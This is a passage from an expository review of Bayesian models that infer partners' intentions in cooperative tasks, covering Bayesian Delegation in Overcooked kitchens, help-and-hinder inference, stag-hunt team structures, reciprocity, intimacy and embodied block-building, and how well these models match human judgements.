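| Divide and Conquer | 71.6 | 61% | 13.1 | 67.2 | 67% | 4.9 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 57% | 17.2 | 75.9 | 62% | 12.0 |

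Being able to share a sub-task made the biggest difference. Ruling it out doubled the time two agents took, mainly because the Divide and Conquer and Greedy models fail in the fully divided kitchen, where one agent has to pass food across to the other. Including shared sub-tasks in the prior lets agents do what "neither agent can finish independently", according to the 2020 conference abstract by Wu and colleagues.

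Replacing the prior with a uniform one made a two-agent team take 15 more steps, while switching off the updating added only 2.3. This is surprising for an algorithm whose main idea is learning from a partner's actions. The likely reason is that the prior does much of the coordinating by itself. Both agents compute it from the same visible kitchen, so they tend to agree on who should do what before either has moved. A uniform prior makes every allocation equally likely, so the agents have to move before they can learn anything.

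The gap of 2.3 steps is also about the size of the statistical uncertainty, since each average has a standard error of around 1.5 steps. The evidence for updating is stronger in particular games. When making salad in the fully divided kitchen, neither cook can do all the sub-tasks, so both must follow the same one of the three possible sub-task orders. Agents that don't learn succeed only if they happen to choose the same order. They also get stuck when one holds the plate and the other holds the lettuce, because neither puts its object down for the other to pick up. Bayesian Delegation can break the deadlock because an agent will yield as long as the team is making progress on one of the sub-tasks. In the easiest game, a plated tomato in the open kitchen, all five methods did about equally well.

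Updating mattered more in teams of three, where turning it off added nearly 7 steps. Wu and colleagues stress that Bayesian Delegation kept its performance with a third agent while most of the other methods got worse, but adding that agent shortened its time by less than one step. Divide and Conquer gained more from the extra agent but still left a third of the sub-tasks unfinished.

### Pairing unlike agents

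A team of copies shares the same prior and the same way of updating, which makes agreement easier. Wu and colleagues therefore also paired each agent with the other four types, none of which it had met before. The 2020 preprint gives the averages over all nine games:

| Average steps | Fixed Beliefs | Uniform Priors | Divide and Conquer | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Bayesian Delegation | 38.3 | 36.6 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
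| With its own type | 37.6 | 49.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |

Three of the four agents did much better when paired with Bayesian Delegation than with copies of themselves. But Uniform Priors also did well with Fixed Beliefs, taking 38.0 steps, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a pair may need only one agent with an informed prior.

The overall ranking is therefore very close. Averaged over its four partners of other types, Bayesian Delegation took 48.3 steps and Uniform Priors 48.8, a gap smaller than the standard error of either figure. Uniform Priors also had an advantage because one of its partners was Bayesian Delegation. With the three partners they had in common, Bayesian Delegation was 0.8 steps faster with Divide and Conquer, 1.8 faster with Greedy and 0.3 slower with Fixed Beliefs. These results give little support for describing it as the best collaborator with unfamiliar agents. It was clearly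 better than the agents that cannot share a sub-task, and about as good as the two that can. The partners were also similar to one another, since all were built on the same list of sub-tasks.

### The cost of planning

In *Resonating Minds*, Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp (2021) ran the published code for Bayesian Delegation. Teams of these agents took 36.5 steps on average, close to the original result, and completed the whole order in 92% of games. But an agent needed about 28 seconds to choose each action, so a game lasted more than 35 minutes, which is too slow for playing with a person.

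Agents that plan less decide faster but perform worse. When Pöppel and colleagues cut the planner from 100 simulated runs of 75 steps to 2 runs of 10 steps, the team needed 1.3 seconds per time step, but the average game grew to 51 steps and success fell to 86%. With one simulated step, the team finished only 53% of its games. The agents use the same Q-values to infer each other's intentions and to choose their own moves, so we can't tell from these figures whether they misread each other or only moved badly.

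Their own model, HAICA, does not use this kind of planning. Each agent infers what its partner is doing, and that inference influences what the agent does next. A setting controls how strong the influence is. HAICA took 0.02 seconds per time step and completed 89% of games, although it needed 61 steps on average. It also did better than Bayesian Delegation at the salad in the open and partly divided kitchens. These figures use the best settings for each kitchen and recipe, which Pöppel and colleagues found by trying every combination. With the partner's influence switched off, HAICA completed 76% of games.

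### Limits that Wu and colleagues name

Bayesian Delegation agents that share a sub-task cannot tell when their own part of it is done. For example, one cook may have to pass a lettuce and a tomato across the divider for another cook to chop. Once the lettuce is on the divider, the first cook could fetch the tomato, but a Bayesian Delegation agent stays assigned to the lettuce until it is chopped. The agent also cannot prepare for a sub-task whose preconditions are unmet, because the prior gives such allocations a probability of zero.

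Wu and colleagues expect larger groups to need other tools, such as hierarchies, norms and conventions, which would also help teams that last beyond one short task. In the preprint, they also consider it risky to use such systems in sensitive areas such as policing, because the agents have no way to talk through a conflict.

### What later work has built on it

The most direct extension, *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026), adds speech. It keeps the allocations and the β of 1.3 but lets new orders arrive during the game. Some games also hide the partner's half of the kitchen, so an agent has to reason from what crosses the shared counter. A chopped vegetable, for example, implies that there is a knife on the other side. When an agent is too unsure about the allocation, it announces what it thinks each cook is doing. The listener treats the message as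 further evidence. It uses a language model to estimate the message's probability under each allocation, then multiplies that probability into the update.

Talking made little difference when both agents could see the whole kitchen. When half of it was hidden, agents finished 18 time steps sooner on average with speech than without, and the advantage generally grew with the number of orders. This supports the original assumption that visible actions can replace talk, and shows how much it depends on what the agents can see. The tests were small, with two layouts and six runs of each set-up. Groholski and colleagues also note that their agents cannot ask questions or negotiate, and that sending messages carries no penalty and messages always arrive.

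*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) cites Bayesian Delegation as a forerunner. In the newer system, a language model chooses what the agent does next, while a separate Bayesian calculation estimates what the partner is doing. Bayesian Delegation replans at every time step, but this agent interrupts its current job only when that estimate has been stable and confident and the partner's actions then become improbable under it. Simpler rules, such as replanning at regular intervals, could earn similar rewards in Overcooked kitchens, but only with more than 100 replans a game, roughly a hundred times as many as this agent needs. The agent also bases its prior on the jobs the partner seems to have done so far, which gives it a memory that Bayesian Delegation lacks.

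Bayesian Delegation did less well in a task where the agent didn't know the recipe. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a robot took turns with a simulated person to cook one of 30 dishes. Many of the dishes begin alike, since water, salt and onion fit every stew and salads use two of the three, so the early actions reveal little about which dish the person is making. A version of Bayesian Delegation adapted to this task added 11.0 steps to meals that should have taken 18.7. It acted on its best guess too early, and each wrong ingredient made the next inference harder.

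Ghose and colleagues' robot added only 0.7 steps. It looks for moves that are useful for many dishes and that leave the person a choice that reveals which dish they are making. If the dish could be a salad or a stew, the robot finishes gathering the shared ingredients and lets the person decide whether the kale goes into the bowl or the pan.

The comparison puts Bayesian Delegation at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues designed it for partners who both know the recipe, and the adapted version had no shared sub-tasks, the feature that helped most in the original tests. But the failure still shows the risk of acting on the most probable explanation as if it were certain. A wrong guess in a salad game wastes a few steps, while a robot that pours tomato into the pan instead of the blender spoils the smoothie.

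## How does a model tell whether a partner means to cooperate?

In the kitchens described so far, everyone wants the same salad, so a cook who blocks the way has made a mistake. In other settings, a partner may be working only for themselves or blocking the way on purpose. A model that allows for this must consider more possible intentions, including intentions towards other people. Most of the evidence on such models comes from simulations and from people judging scenes they took no part in, so it is more informative about recognising a cooperative partner than about working with one.

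### Helping and hindering as goals

"Chop the tomato" describes a state of the kitchen. "Help Alice" does not, because what helps her depends on what she wants. Someone might push her forward, clear an obstacle or step aside, and these movements look nothing alike. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, therefore defined helping as a goal about another agent's goal. The helper's reward is

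R(helper) = ρ × E[R(other)] − cost

E[R(other)] is the reward the helper expects the other agent to get, and the cost is the cost of the helper's own action. The number ρ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer, and its size sets how much effort the agent will put into helping or hindering. With ρ at 2, an agent would take three steps costing 1 each to raise the other's expected reward by 2, but not to raise it by 1.

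An observer usually has to infer both agents' goals at once. If a large figure rolls a boulder out of a doorway, this helps a small figure who wants the flower on the other side, but not one who wants a tree on the near side. The model calculates how well each combination of goals explains both figures' movements, then adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which the large figure is helping.

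Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults 24 animated scenes, stopping each one at four points. Participants chose flower, tree, help or hinder as the large figure's goal. The inverse planning model's probabilities correlated with people's judgements at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. An alternative model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures, had correlations of 0.67 and 0.66, even though the researchers had fitted it to people's answers. The cue model did slightly better on the flower and the tree, so inverse planning had an advantage only for social goals.

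People sometimes saw help where the model did not. In one scene, the large figure pushed the small one a step towards a nearby flower and then left for the tree. The model did not classify this as help because the small figure was already so close to the flower that it didn't need the push. The model also cannot explain why people help with a goal they think is hopeless, since there is no expected reward to increase.

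Whether an act is meant as help also depends on what the helper knows. Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013), in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, tested this with ten-month-old babies. A lion puppet repeatedly chose one of two toys, and then doors blocked its way to both. One elephant puppet opened the door to the toy the lion had chosen, and another opened the door to the other toy. When the elephants had watched the lion choose, 24 of 30 babies reached for the elephant that gave access to the chosen toy. When the elephants had been absent, only 14 of 30 did. The number was also 14 of 30 when the lion had only one toy available at first, so its choice showed no preference.

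The elephants opened the doors the same way each time, so their movements alone cannot explain the difference. In an older experiment, babies preferred a puppet that pushed a climber uphill to one that pushed it down. That result was easier to dispute, and critics argued that the babies simply liked whichever puppet they associated with the climber's bouncing, as Hamlin (2015) recounts in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*.

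A partner who means to help can also get in the way. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, give the example of a child whose help with the shopping makes it take longer. In their animations, a red figure tries to reach a star in time while a blue one moves boxes. People then judged how responsible blue was for the outcome. The best predictor of their answers combined blue's apparent intention with an estimate of whether the outcome would have been different without blue. In the first experiment, this combination correlated with people's answers at 0.93, compared with 0.90 for intention alone and 0.68 for the estimate alone.

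### Who is on whose team

An observer of two people only has to decide whether they are cooperating, but in a group of three, two may be cooperating against the third. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) represents such arrangements with Composable Team Hierarchies. These use the same two planning methods as Bayesian Delegation, best response and joint planning. Since the agents here may not share a goal, best response maximises one agent's own reward, and joint planning maximises the team's total. A third operation, *replacement*, removes some players from the game and substitutes predictions of what they will do, leaving a smaller game for the rest.

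The new idea is to chain the operations. Planning produces predictions, replacement uses them to make a smaller game, and planning can then be applied to that game. The chain has to start with a simple assumption about a player, for example that they move at random.

Shum and colleagues applied this to a stag hunt with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare stays still and is worth 1 point to the hunter who catches it. A stag runs from nearby hunters, and at least two of them have to enter its square at the same moment to catch it. They split its 20 points. The game ends with the first catch, so a hunter who catches a hare ends everyone else's hunt.

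Suppose hunters A and B are a team and C is alone. The model can start by assuming that C moves at random, and plan jointly for A and B on that basis. It can then hold A and B to their joint plan and compute C's best response, which predicts what C would do if it anticipated that plan. Another layer could represent an A who expects B and C to work together against A. Three hunters can be divided into teams in five ways, and each division can have several layers, so the modeller has to limit the depth.

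Bayes' rule and the softmax rule then apply as they did for sub-tasks, with team structures as the candidates. Suppose C can step only east, toward a stag that B is chasing, or west, toward a hare. A step east is worth 2 more than a step west if C is on B's team, and 2 less if C is alone. With β at 1 and equal priors, one step east raises the belief that B and C are a team to 0.88.

Suppose C turns back towards the hare just as the two hunters are about to corner the stag. For a teammate, this is a much worse mistake than an early step west would have been, because it loses 20 points. If the gap between the two moves has grown to 4 under both explanations, the belief falls to 0.12. The later move counts for more here, whereas a step each way cancelled out in the earlier kitchen example. One of the nine scenes in the study has a last-minute reversal like this, and human onlookers also changed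 their minds.

The amount of computation the method needs grows quickly with the number of agents. Teammates in a stag hunt also move towards the same square, so an observer could often guess the teams from which players are converging. Shum and colleagues suggest harder tests, with doors to open or players who can block each other. They also assume that the teams already exist, and don't address how a newcomer should choose one.

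### Valuing those who reciprocate

Knowing who is on whose team does not settle whether to give something up for a stranger. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent for this decision, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values another player's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other player is of its own type:

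U = R(self) + Σ bⱼ × R(j)

Here R(j) is player j's payoff and bⱼ is the probability that j is also a Bayesian Reciprocator.

Suppose Bob can either pay 1 to give Alice 3 or keep his money. Giving is worth −1 + 3b to him and keeping is worth 0, so he gives when b is above 1/3. The agents start with b at 0.5, so Bob will give to a stranger. If b rose to 0.9, he would pay up to 2.7 to give Alice the same 3.

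Alice might instead be selfish and value only her own payoff, or altruistic and value everyone's payoff as much as her own. Bob cannot see her type, so he infers it from her choices. The table shows his calculation, with the other half of the prior split equally between the selfish and altruistic types. It assumes each player accidentally makes the wrong choice one time in 40, the usual rate in the simulations.

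| What Bob has seen | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alice gives | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Alice keeps | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Bob keeps, then Alice keeps | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Bob keeps, then Alice gives | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

In the last row, Alice has been generous to someone who gave her nothing, so Bob concludes that she is altruistic. He now puts the probability that she is a reciprocator at only 0.05, so he keeps his money. The agent stops helping people once it is confident that they would help anyone. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator".

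### Why a refusal is ambiguous

Alice keeps her money in both the third and fourth rows, but Bob draws opposite conclusions. If she refuses to give at the start, she is probably selfish, because a reciprocator would have given. If Bob has already refused her, a reciprocator would also refuse, because she would now think Bob was selfish. To interpret her refusal, Bob therefore has to consider what she believes about him.

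This second layer of reasoning lets the players recover from accidents. Suppose both are reciprocators and Bob keeps his money by mistake. Alice then refuses to give, but Bob understands why and gives at the next opportunity. His gift raises her belief that he is a reciprocator back to 0.5, so she gives again. If Bob had not considered the reason for her refusal, he would have concluded that she was selfish, and the two would have stopped cooperating.

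Alice's belief about Bob depends on what she thinks he believes about her, which depends on what he thinks she believes about him, and so on without end. Many computational models stop after a fixed number of layers. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues object that this approach takes a lot of computation and gives unstable beliefs, and that the number of models grows exponentially with the number of layers.

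Some models avoid an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs by assuming that players who saw the same events know they all saw them. If Alice and Bob are two such players, Bob can take Alice's view of him to be whatever an outsider would conclude from the events they both saw. Alice can work out Bob's view of her in the same way, so one shared set of beliefs replaces the endless layers. In Bayesian Delegation, agents similarly judge their own actions from the outside.

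The shortcut takes little computation when every interaction is public, or when each is private to the players involved. If different groups see different events, an agent may need a separate set of beliefs for every possible group of observers, up to 1,024 sets for ten players.

People also seem to think about how others will interpret them. *Recursive Mind Reading Is Adapted to Reputation Management* (2025) found that participants in an economic game (n = 87) changed their strategies depending on whether observers would learn of their reputational motives.

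An agent that reasons this way can also deceive. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg used a fixed number of layers of reasoning to build a blue figure with one goal for what happens to a red figure and another for what red believes about blue. In one scene, blue picks up a box as if to clear red's path but leaves it there, so red has to turn back and runs out of time. The trick works because red assumes that blue isn't trying to influence what red thinks of it. Onlookers mostly recognized the deception. Across all the scenes with these more sophisticated agents, the model's inferences about blue's intentions correlated with the onlookers' inferences at 0.94.

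### Competing with selfish players

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested whether the Bayesian Reciprocator could compete in an evolving population. Their main simulations had ten players and a program that generated a new decision each time, varying the options, costs and benefits. Every so often, a randomly chosen player copied another player's type, with higher earners more likely to be copied. Players also occasionally switched to a random type, which kept every type available.

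When pairs met in private, the selfish type won if they played fewer than three rounds together. With three or more rounds, the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type. In nine-round games, it beat the selfish type as long as less than 30% of choices were accidental. Players needed more rounds to learn each other's types when accidents were more frequent.

In another set of simulations, no two players met more than once, but others could watch. The Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type once enough interactions were public, because a player who refused a known cooperator lost the help of everyone who saw it. Misreading an action did much more damage than taking one by accident. When players misread 7.5% or more of what they saw, the selfish type took over. The shared-belief shortcut is vulnerable to these errors because players who have seen different things still assume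 that they agree.

The researchers also used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. This let them include well-known fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. In populations of 100, cooperation among the fixed strategies broke down once the error rate exceeded 10%. The Bayesian Reciprocator still outperformed them at two to three times that rate, and it was the most common type in nearly all the conditions tested.

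These results are good evidence that inferring intentions can be worthwhile, but the agent had an advantage because its prior covered exactly the types of player in the tournament. The fixed strategies also remembered only the previous round, so none of them could build up trust over many rounds and then betray it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can imitate the agent's behaviour without adopting it. That may be true over a long series of small exchanges, but a player could cooperate in small exchanges and then cheat in a large one.

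Another simulation suggests that learning about a partner does little to increase cooperation unless the agent also values the partner's outcomes. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) uses a separate setting to fix how much an agent values those outcomes. With a cooperative partner, adding the ability to learn about that partner raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8% at most. Agents that valued the partner's outcomes more cooperated almost all the time, with or without learning. The Bayesian Reciprocator cannot separate the two effects because its beliefs determine how much it values its partner's outcomes.

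### Closeness and concern

Two colleagues may care a great deal about each other's success and still not want to drink from the same cup. Chen and colleagues therefore model closeness separately from concern for another's welfare. In their model, a relationship works like a wall in a maze, making some actions more costly than others. Leaving out the weights on each term, the value of something two people do together is

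U = desire × satisfaction − effort − risk × (1 − I)^γ

Desire is how much the pair want something, and satisfaction is how fully the action provides it. Risk is how much the action exposes them to each other, for example through saliva or private information. The intimacy of the relationship, I, ranges from 0 to 1, and γ sets how intimacy reduces the discomfort.

Suppose two people want to share a burrito and γ is 1. Biting from the same end takes no effort but has a risk of 0.8. Fetching a knife takes an effort of 0.3 and has no risk. For near-strangers with an intimacy of 0.1, the discomfort of biting is 0.72, so they fetch the knife. For a couple with an intimacy of 0.9, it is only 0.08, so they bite. Seeing two people bite is therefore evidence that they are close. If the nearest knife is far enough away that fetching it takes an effort of 0.9, even near-strangers would rather bite, so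 seeing two people bite is much weaker evidence that they are close.

The September 2026 study tested this reasoning with short stories about two people. Participants rated whatever the story left out, then rated it again after learning what the pair did. The pair either gave up on sharing, shared carefully, with more effort, or shared in a way that left them vulnerable to each other. The model had to predict how much the ratings would change.

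| Stories | Participants knew | Participants inferred | People | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | The relationship | Desire for the food | 718 | 0.991 |
| Food | Desire for the food | The relationship | 359 | 0.987 |
| Earbuds, blankets, secrets and so on | One of the two | The other | 477 | 0.988 |

In four of the six experiments, participants also inferred how much effort careful sharing would have taken. After reading that two people in a formal relationship had bitten from the same burrito, they tended to conclude that the utensils were far away.

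Chen and colleagues compared the full model with two simpler ones. A version without discomfort predicted almost the same thing for every relationship. A version with only discomfort correctly predicted that riskier sharing is a sign of closeness, but not that the sign is weaker when the pair are very hungry. The weights fitted to the food stories also predicted the other stories well (correlation 0.977), so the model was not just capturing a dislike of other people's saliva.

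The correlations are for averages over 16 stories, and averaging removes much of the variation between people and between stories. After seeing where the model's first predictions were wrong, the researchers also adjusted how it weighs alternative actions. All the participants lived in the United States, and what counts as risky varies between cultures. For example, greeting a new acquaintance with a kiss on the cheek is ordinary in some places.

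The model also treats each pair as a single planner with one view of the relationship. That suits an onlooker, but the model cannot represent two people who disagree about how close they are, or one who shares food only reluctantly. A partner deciding whether to offer someone a bite would need to consider these possibilities.

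## How closely do the models' beliefs follow human judgements?

People watching a scene usually favour the explanation that the model rates most likely, but their confidence rises more slowly than the model's. Onlookers' average ratings correlated at 0.78 with the beliefs of Bayesian Delegation and at 0.90 with those of the stag-hunt model. Researchers disagree about whether such a match means that people reason as the model does. The correlations also don't measure whether the people or the model are right about the partner.

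### How the comparison works

Researchers show people a short scene, pause it and ask how likely each candidate intention is. They show a few more actions and ask again. The answers form a belief trajectory, such as 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 for "chop the tomato". The researchers then give the model the same actions and compare the trajectory of its posteriors with the human one.

In the kitchen experiment by Wu and colleagues, each question showed the recipe, the possible next sub-tasks and the paths the two chefs had just taken. One practice question gave three explanations: the blue chef is plating the tomato while the red chef does nothing, the red chef is plating it while the blue chef does nothing, or they are plating it together. Participants rated each explanation on a slider from "not likely at all" to "certainly".

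Slider ratings don't have to add up to 1 as probabilities do, so the researchers divided each person's ratings by their total before averaging across people. Someone who sets the three sliders at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 ends up with 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Someone who sets them at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 ends up with the same values, but may have found all three explanations unconvincing. Dividing by the total removes that doubt from the data, and a posterior over a fixed list of explanations can't represent it either.

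### Measuring the match

A correlation can be high even when two sets of numbers are far apart, as long as they rise and fall together. The *root mean square error* measures how far apart they are. It is the square root of the average squared difference between the model's judgements and people's at each point, so zero means a perfect match.

The table compares some invented human ratings with the beliefs from the earlier example, in which a cook takes two steps towards a tomato.

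| | Start | After one step | After two steps | Correlation with people | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | | |
| Model with β at 1.3 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Model with β at 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.998 | 0.05 |

With β at 1.3, the correlation is high because both trajectories go up. But after one step the model's belief in the tomato is close to 1, while people have only begun to lean towards it. A second cook who waits for a belief of 0.9 before starting on the lettuce would start after one step using the model's beliefs, but would still be waiting after two using people's.

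A model's beliefs can also be close to people's but correlate poorly with them. If the model goes 0.50, 0.52, 0.50 and people go 0.51, 0.50, 0.52, the typical gap is only 0.02, but the correlation is −0.87. Neither set of beliefs has really changed, so the correlation reflects only jitter. It is better to have both measures, and better still to see the trajectories themselves.

A correlation is also hard to interpret without an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit is below 1 even for a perfect model, because people disagree and another group of participants would give somewhat different averages. Researchers can estimate this limit by splitting the participants into two random halves and correlating the halves' averages. If the halves correlate at 0.80, the usual correction for sample size puts the limit for the whole group at about 0.94. Neither the kitchen study nor the stag-hunt study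 reports an upper limit, so we don't know how much of the remaining gap a better model could close.

Researchers use simplified models as a lower limit, and these can match human judgements better than one might expect. In a 2020 conference version of their paper, Wu and colleagues included a model that gave every task allocation the same probability, whatever happened in the scenes. Its correlation with people's judgements was still 0.29, so the baseline for the other models in this experiment was well above zero. This is probably because, when a question has more options, each one gets a smaller share of the total, both in the model's beliefs and in people's rescaled ratings.

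### Onlookers in the kitchen

The journal version by Wu and colleagues lists 60 participants, and the preprint lists 45. According to the preprint's appendix, the researchers recruited 60 people online, paid them $0.80 each for 10 to 15 minutes, and kept the 45 whose answers to two practice questions showed they understood the task. Each participant saw six scenes, spread over 15 questions, and made 51 ratings. In some scenes the division of labour was obvious from the start, and in others it became clear only as the chefs worked.

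The rivals were the four simplified agents from the cooking games. The correlations come from a figure in the preprint.

| Model | What it leaves out | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | | 0.78 |
| Uniform Priors | The preference for quick sub-tasks | 0.69 |
| Fixed Beliefs | Learning from the chefs' actions | 0.69 |
| Divide and Conquer | Shared sub-tasks | 0.56 |
| Greedy | The partner's work | 0.17 |

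The prior and the updating contributed about equally to the model's match with human judgements. In the games with two agents, the prior had mattered far more because it helped the agents agree on a plan before either had moved. That benefit doesn't apply to an onlooker explaining what the chefs did. Leaving out shared sub-tasks weakened the match more than leaving out the prior or the updating, and it had also hurt performance most in the games. People evidently considered that the chefs might be working on something together.

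Updating was most useful in the scene mentioned earlier, where a chef's move to put a tomato on the counter is ambiguous at first. Bayesian Delegation's initial beliefs differed from the participants', but after the next few moves it favored the same explanation they did. Fixed Beliefs could not have made this correction because it never updates its initial beliefs.

In at least two other scenes, Bayesian Delegation was much more confident than the participants, although it ranked the same allocation first. A correlation of 0.78 does not show this kind of difference, and the researchers do not report a root mean square error.

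The evidence that Bayesian Delegation beats its closest rivals is also weaker than it appears in the table. The ratings for each of the 15 questions add up to 1, so only 36 of the 51 numbers are free to vary, and they all come from six scenes. Even with 51 independent numbers, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.78 would run from about 0.64 to 0.87, which includes 0.69. All the models were compared with the same ratings, so a direct test of the difference might be more sensitive than this rough check. The advantage over Divide and Conquer and Greedy looks better supported.

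### Onlookers at the stag hunt

Shum and colleagues showed 37 participants nine scenes from their three-hunter stag hunt. After each of three moves, participants rated how likely it was that each of the three pairs of hunters was cooperating. This gave 81 averaged ratings, one for each pair after each move in each scene. The ratings for the three pairs did not have to add up to 1, because all three hunters might be on one team.

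A second experiment used the same scenes but asked people to choose each hunter's next move. This produced 216 numbers, each the share of participants who chose a particular move. The researchers compared three ways of making predictions. The *Bayesian average* combines the predictions of all the team structures, weighted by each structure's posterior probability. *Single best* uses only the structure that best explains the moves. *Level-K* assumes that hunters respond to one another but cannot plan as a team.

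| | Who is cooperating: correlation | Error | Next move: correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Single best | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Level-K | | | 0.38 | 0.41 |

For judgements about teams, the first two correlations are close, but the single best version's error is 50% larger. It picks the right teams but treats them as certain, which people did not do.

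Participants could often tell from a single move who was hunting with whom, before anyone had caught anything. They also changed their minds quickly. In one scene, A seems to follow B towards a stag, then turns and goes for a hare. After that one turn, people reversed their judgement about the team, and so did the model. A rule that counted how many moves the hunters had made in the same direction would have taken longer to reverse.

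Overall, the model's beliefs were closer to 0 or 1 than people's were, and they approached those values sooner. In one scene, however, people decided that B and C were a team sooner than the model did. Shum and colleagues suggest that this is because people expect cooperation, whereas their model began with equal probabilities for all team structures. Giving cooperative structures a higher prior brought the model's beliefs closer to people's in that scene.

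It is less clear why people are more cautious in general. They may expect the hunters to make more mistakes or to change their plans. Some of the caution may also come from averaging people's answers. If eight onlookers out of ten put the probability of a team at 0.95 and the other two put it at 0.05, the average is 0.77, although none of them is that unsure.

### Inferring goals from bodies and blocks

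These games represent a cook as a marker on a grid and a hunter as a dot. Real partners have two hands, and the objects they pick up may be supporting other objects. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model for such cases called GenEA, or "generative embodied agent".

GenEA plans in three stages. It first chooses an action, such as picking up a block, setting it aside or putting it in its final place. It then works out how the hands would have to move, allowing for small errors. Finally, a physics simulation shows what gravity does to the blocks. The probability of a whole plan, given a goal, is

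P(plan | goal) ∝ exp(−κC)

where C is the cost of the plan, measured as the kinetic energy of its movements, and κ does the same job as β. This is the softmax rule applied to complete plans instead of single steps.

The physics matters because a person can use gravity to move some of the blocks. For example, pulling out a red block that supports others may drop them exactly where they need to be, even though the red block may look like an odd place to start. A planner that ignores gravity has to move those blocks by hand, so it would underrate the move and might infer the wrong goal.

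In the first experiment, 60 people saw arrangements of five coloured blocks. Some questions showed a person's hand or hands on the blocks and asked which of two finished arrangements the person wanted. Others showed the start and the finish and asked which of two actions had come first. GenEA's preferences between the two options correlated with people's at 0.88 across both kinds of question. It did significantly better than the same planner without physics. It also beat the vision-language model ChatGPT 5 and simple rules, such as choosing the arrangement that moves the blocks the shortest distance. The ChatGPT 5 result may not hold for the newer models that have since replaced it.

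This test is demanding in one respect, because Shah and colleagues scored each question by how strongly people preferred the more popular answer. To get a high correlation, a model had to distinguish clear cases from doubtful ones as well as pick the more popular answer.

In other respects the test is narrower than the kitchen and stag-hunt experiments. Each question concerns one action at one moment, so GenEA's 0.88 is evidence about how people interpret an action but not about how they revise a belief as actions accumulate. Shah and colleagues also standardised the model's predictions before comparing them with people's ratings, so the comparison cannot show whether GenEA, too, is more confident than people are.

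Two further experiments, with 60 participants each, used the same approach for other judgements. GenEA's predictions correlated at 0.93 with people's views on whether a builder had used one hand or two, and at 0.91 with their ratings of how hard it would be to cross a row of platforms. People rated the crossing as harder when the platforms were wood instead of stone, because light platforms tip more easily. GenEA reproduced this difference, but the planner without physics could not.

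The researchers also recorded how long people took to answer. The more GenEA's probabilities for the two options differed, the faster people answered, with correlations of −0.54 in the first experiment and −0.59 in the one about hands. This goes beyond matching people's final answers, since nobody had fitted the model to response times. But most theories would predict faster answers to easier questions, and in the experiment about hands, the planner without physics explained response times just as well.

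### Does a good fit show how people reason?

A Bayesian model can match people's judgements even if people aren't doing anything like Bayesian inference. One reason is that the models are fitted to averages. Suppose ten onlookers each put the probability of teamwork at 0 until some detail convinces them, and at 1 from then on. If two are convinced after the first move, a total of five after the second and eight after the third, the average rises smoothly from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8. A model that updates gradually could match this average perfectly, even though none of the ten updated gradually.

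The same problem affects a conclusion from the stag hunt. Shum and colleagues argue that a full Bayesian approach seems to be needed, because the Bayesian average matched people better than the single best structure did. But the group's average would also look Bayesian if each onlooker settled on a single team structure without weighing up the alternatives, and the more probable structures attracted more onlookers. The researchers found no systematic differences between individuals, which counts against a subgroup of people who see cooperation everywhere, but not against people settling on different answers more or less by chance.

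The choice of scenes also affects the result. Suppose a model and a group of people rate four ambiguous moments between 0.4 and 0.6, with zero correlation between their ratings. Now add four obvious moments, which the model rates 0.05 or 0.95 and people rate 0.1 or 0.9, always on the same side of 0.5. The correlation over all eight moments is 0.95, even though the model is no better at the ambiguous ones. Similarly, the food-truck model separated the broad types of story well but hardly tracked people's ratings within a type. Researchers designed the scenes in all three experiments described here, and nobody knows how often real partners produce the same mix of clear and ambiguous moments.

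Wu and colleagues describe β as their only free parameter and set it to the value that best matched people's ratings, but the model's prior also changed between versions of the paper. The conference version based the prior on the distance between the two objects in a sub-task, ran its simulations with β at 0.9, and reported a correlation of 0.73. The preprint based the prior on the estimated cost of finishing the sub-task, set β to 1.3, and reported 0.78. Both versions describe 45 participants who each gave 51 ratings. The researchers may have changed the prior to make the agents cook better, which would be a good reason, but counting one free parameter still understates how much they could adjust after seeing the ratings.

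Finally, the human judgements come only from people who passed a check. Wu and colleagues left out a quarter of their participants. Shah and colleagues left out 23 of 83 in the first block experiment because their answers changed when the same arrangement appeared in different colours. These exclusions are sensible for studying attentive people, but they also make the remaining answers more consistent, and therefore easier to predict, than those of the people a machine would work with.

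### Marcus and Davis's criticism

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis raised objections of this kind to Bayesian models of thinking in general, arguing in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (2013) that much of the models' apparent success was due to selection.

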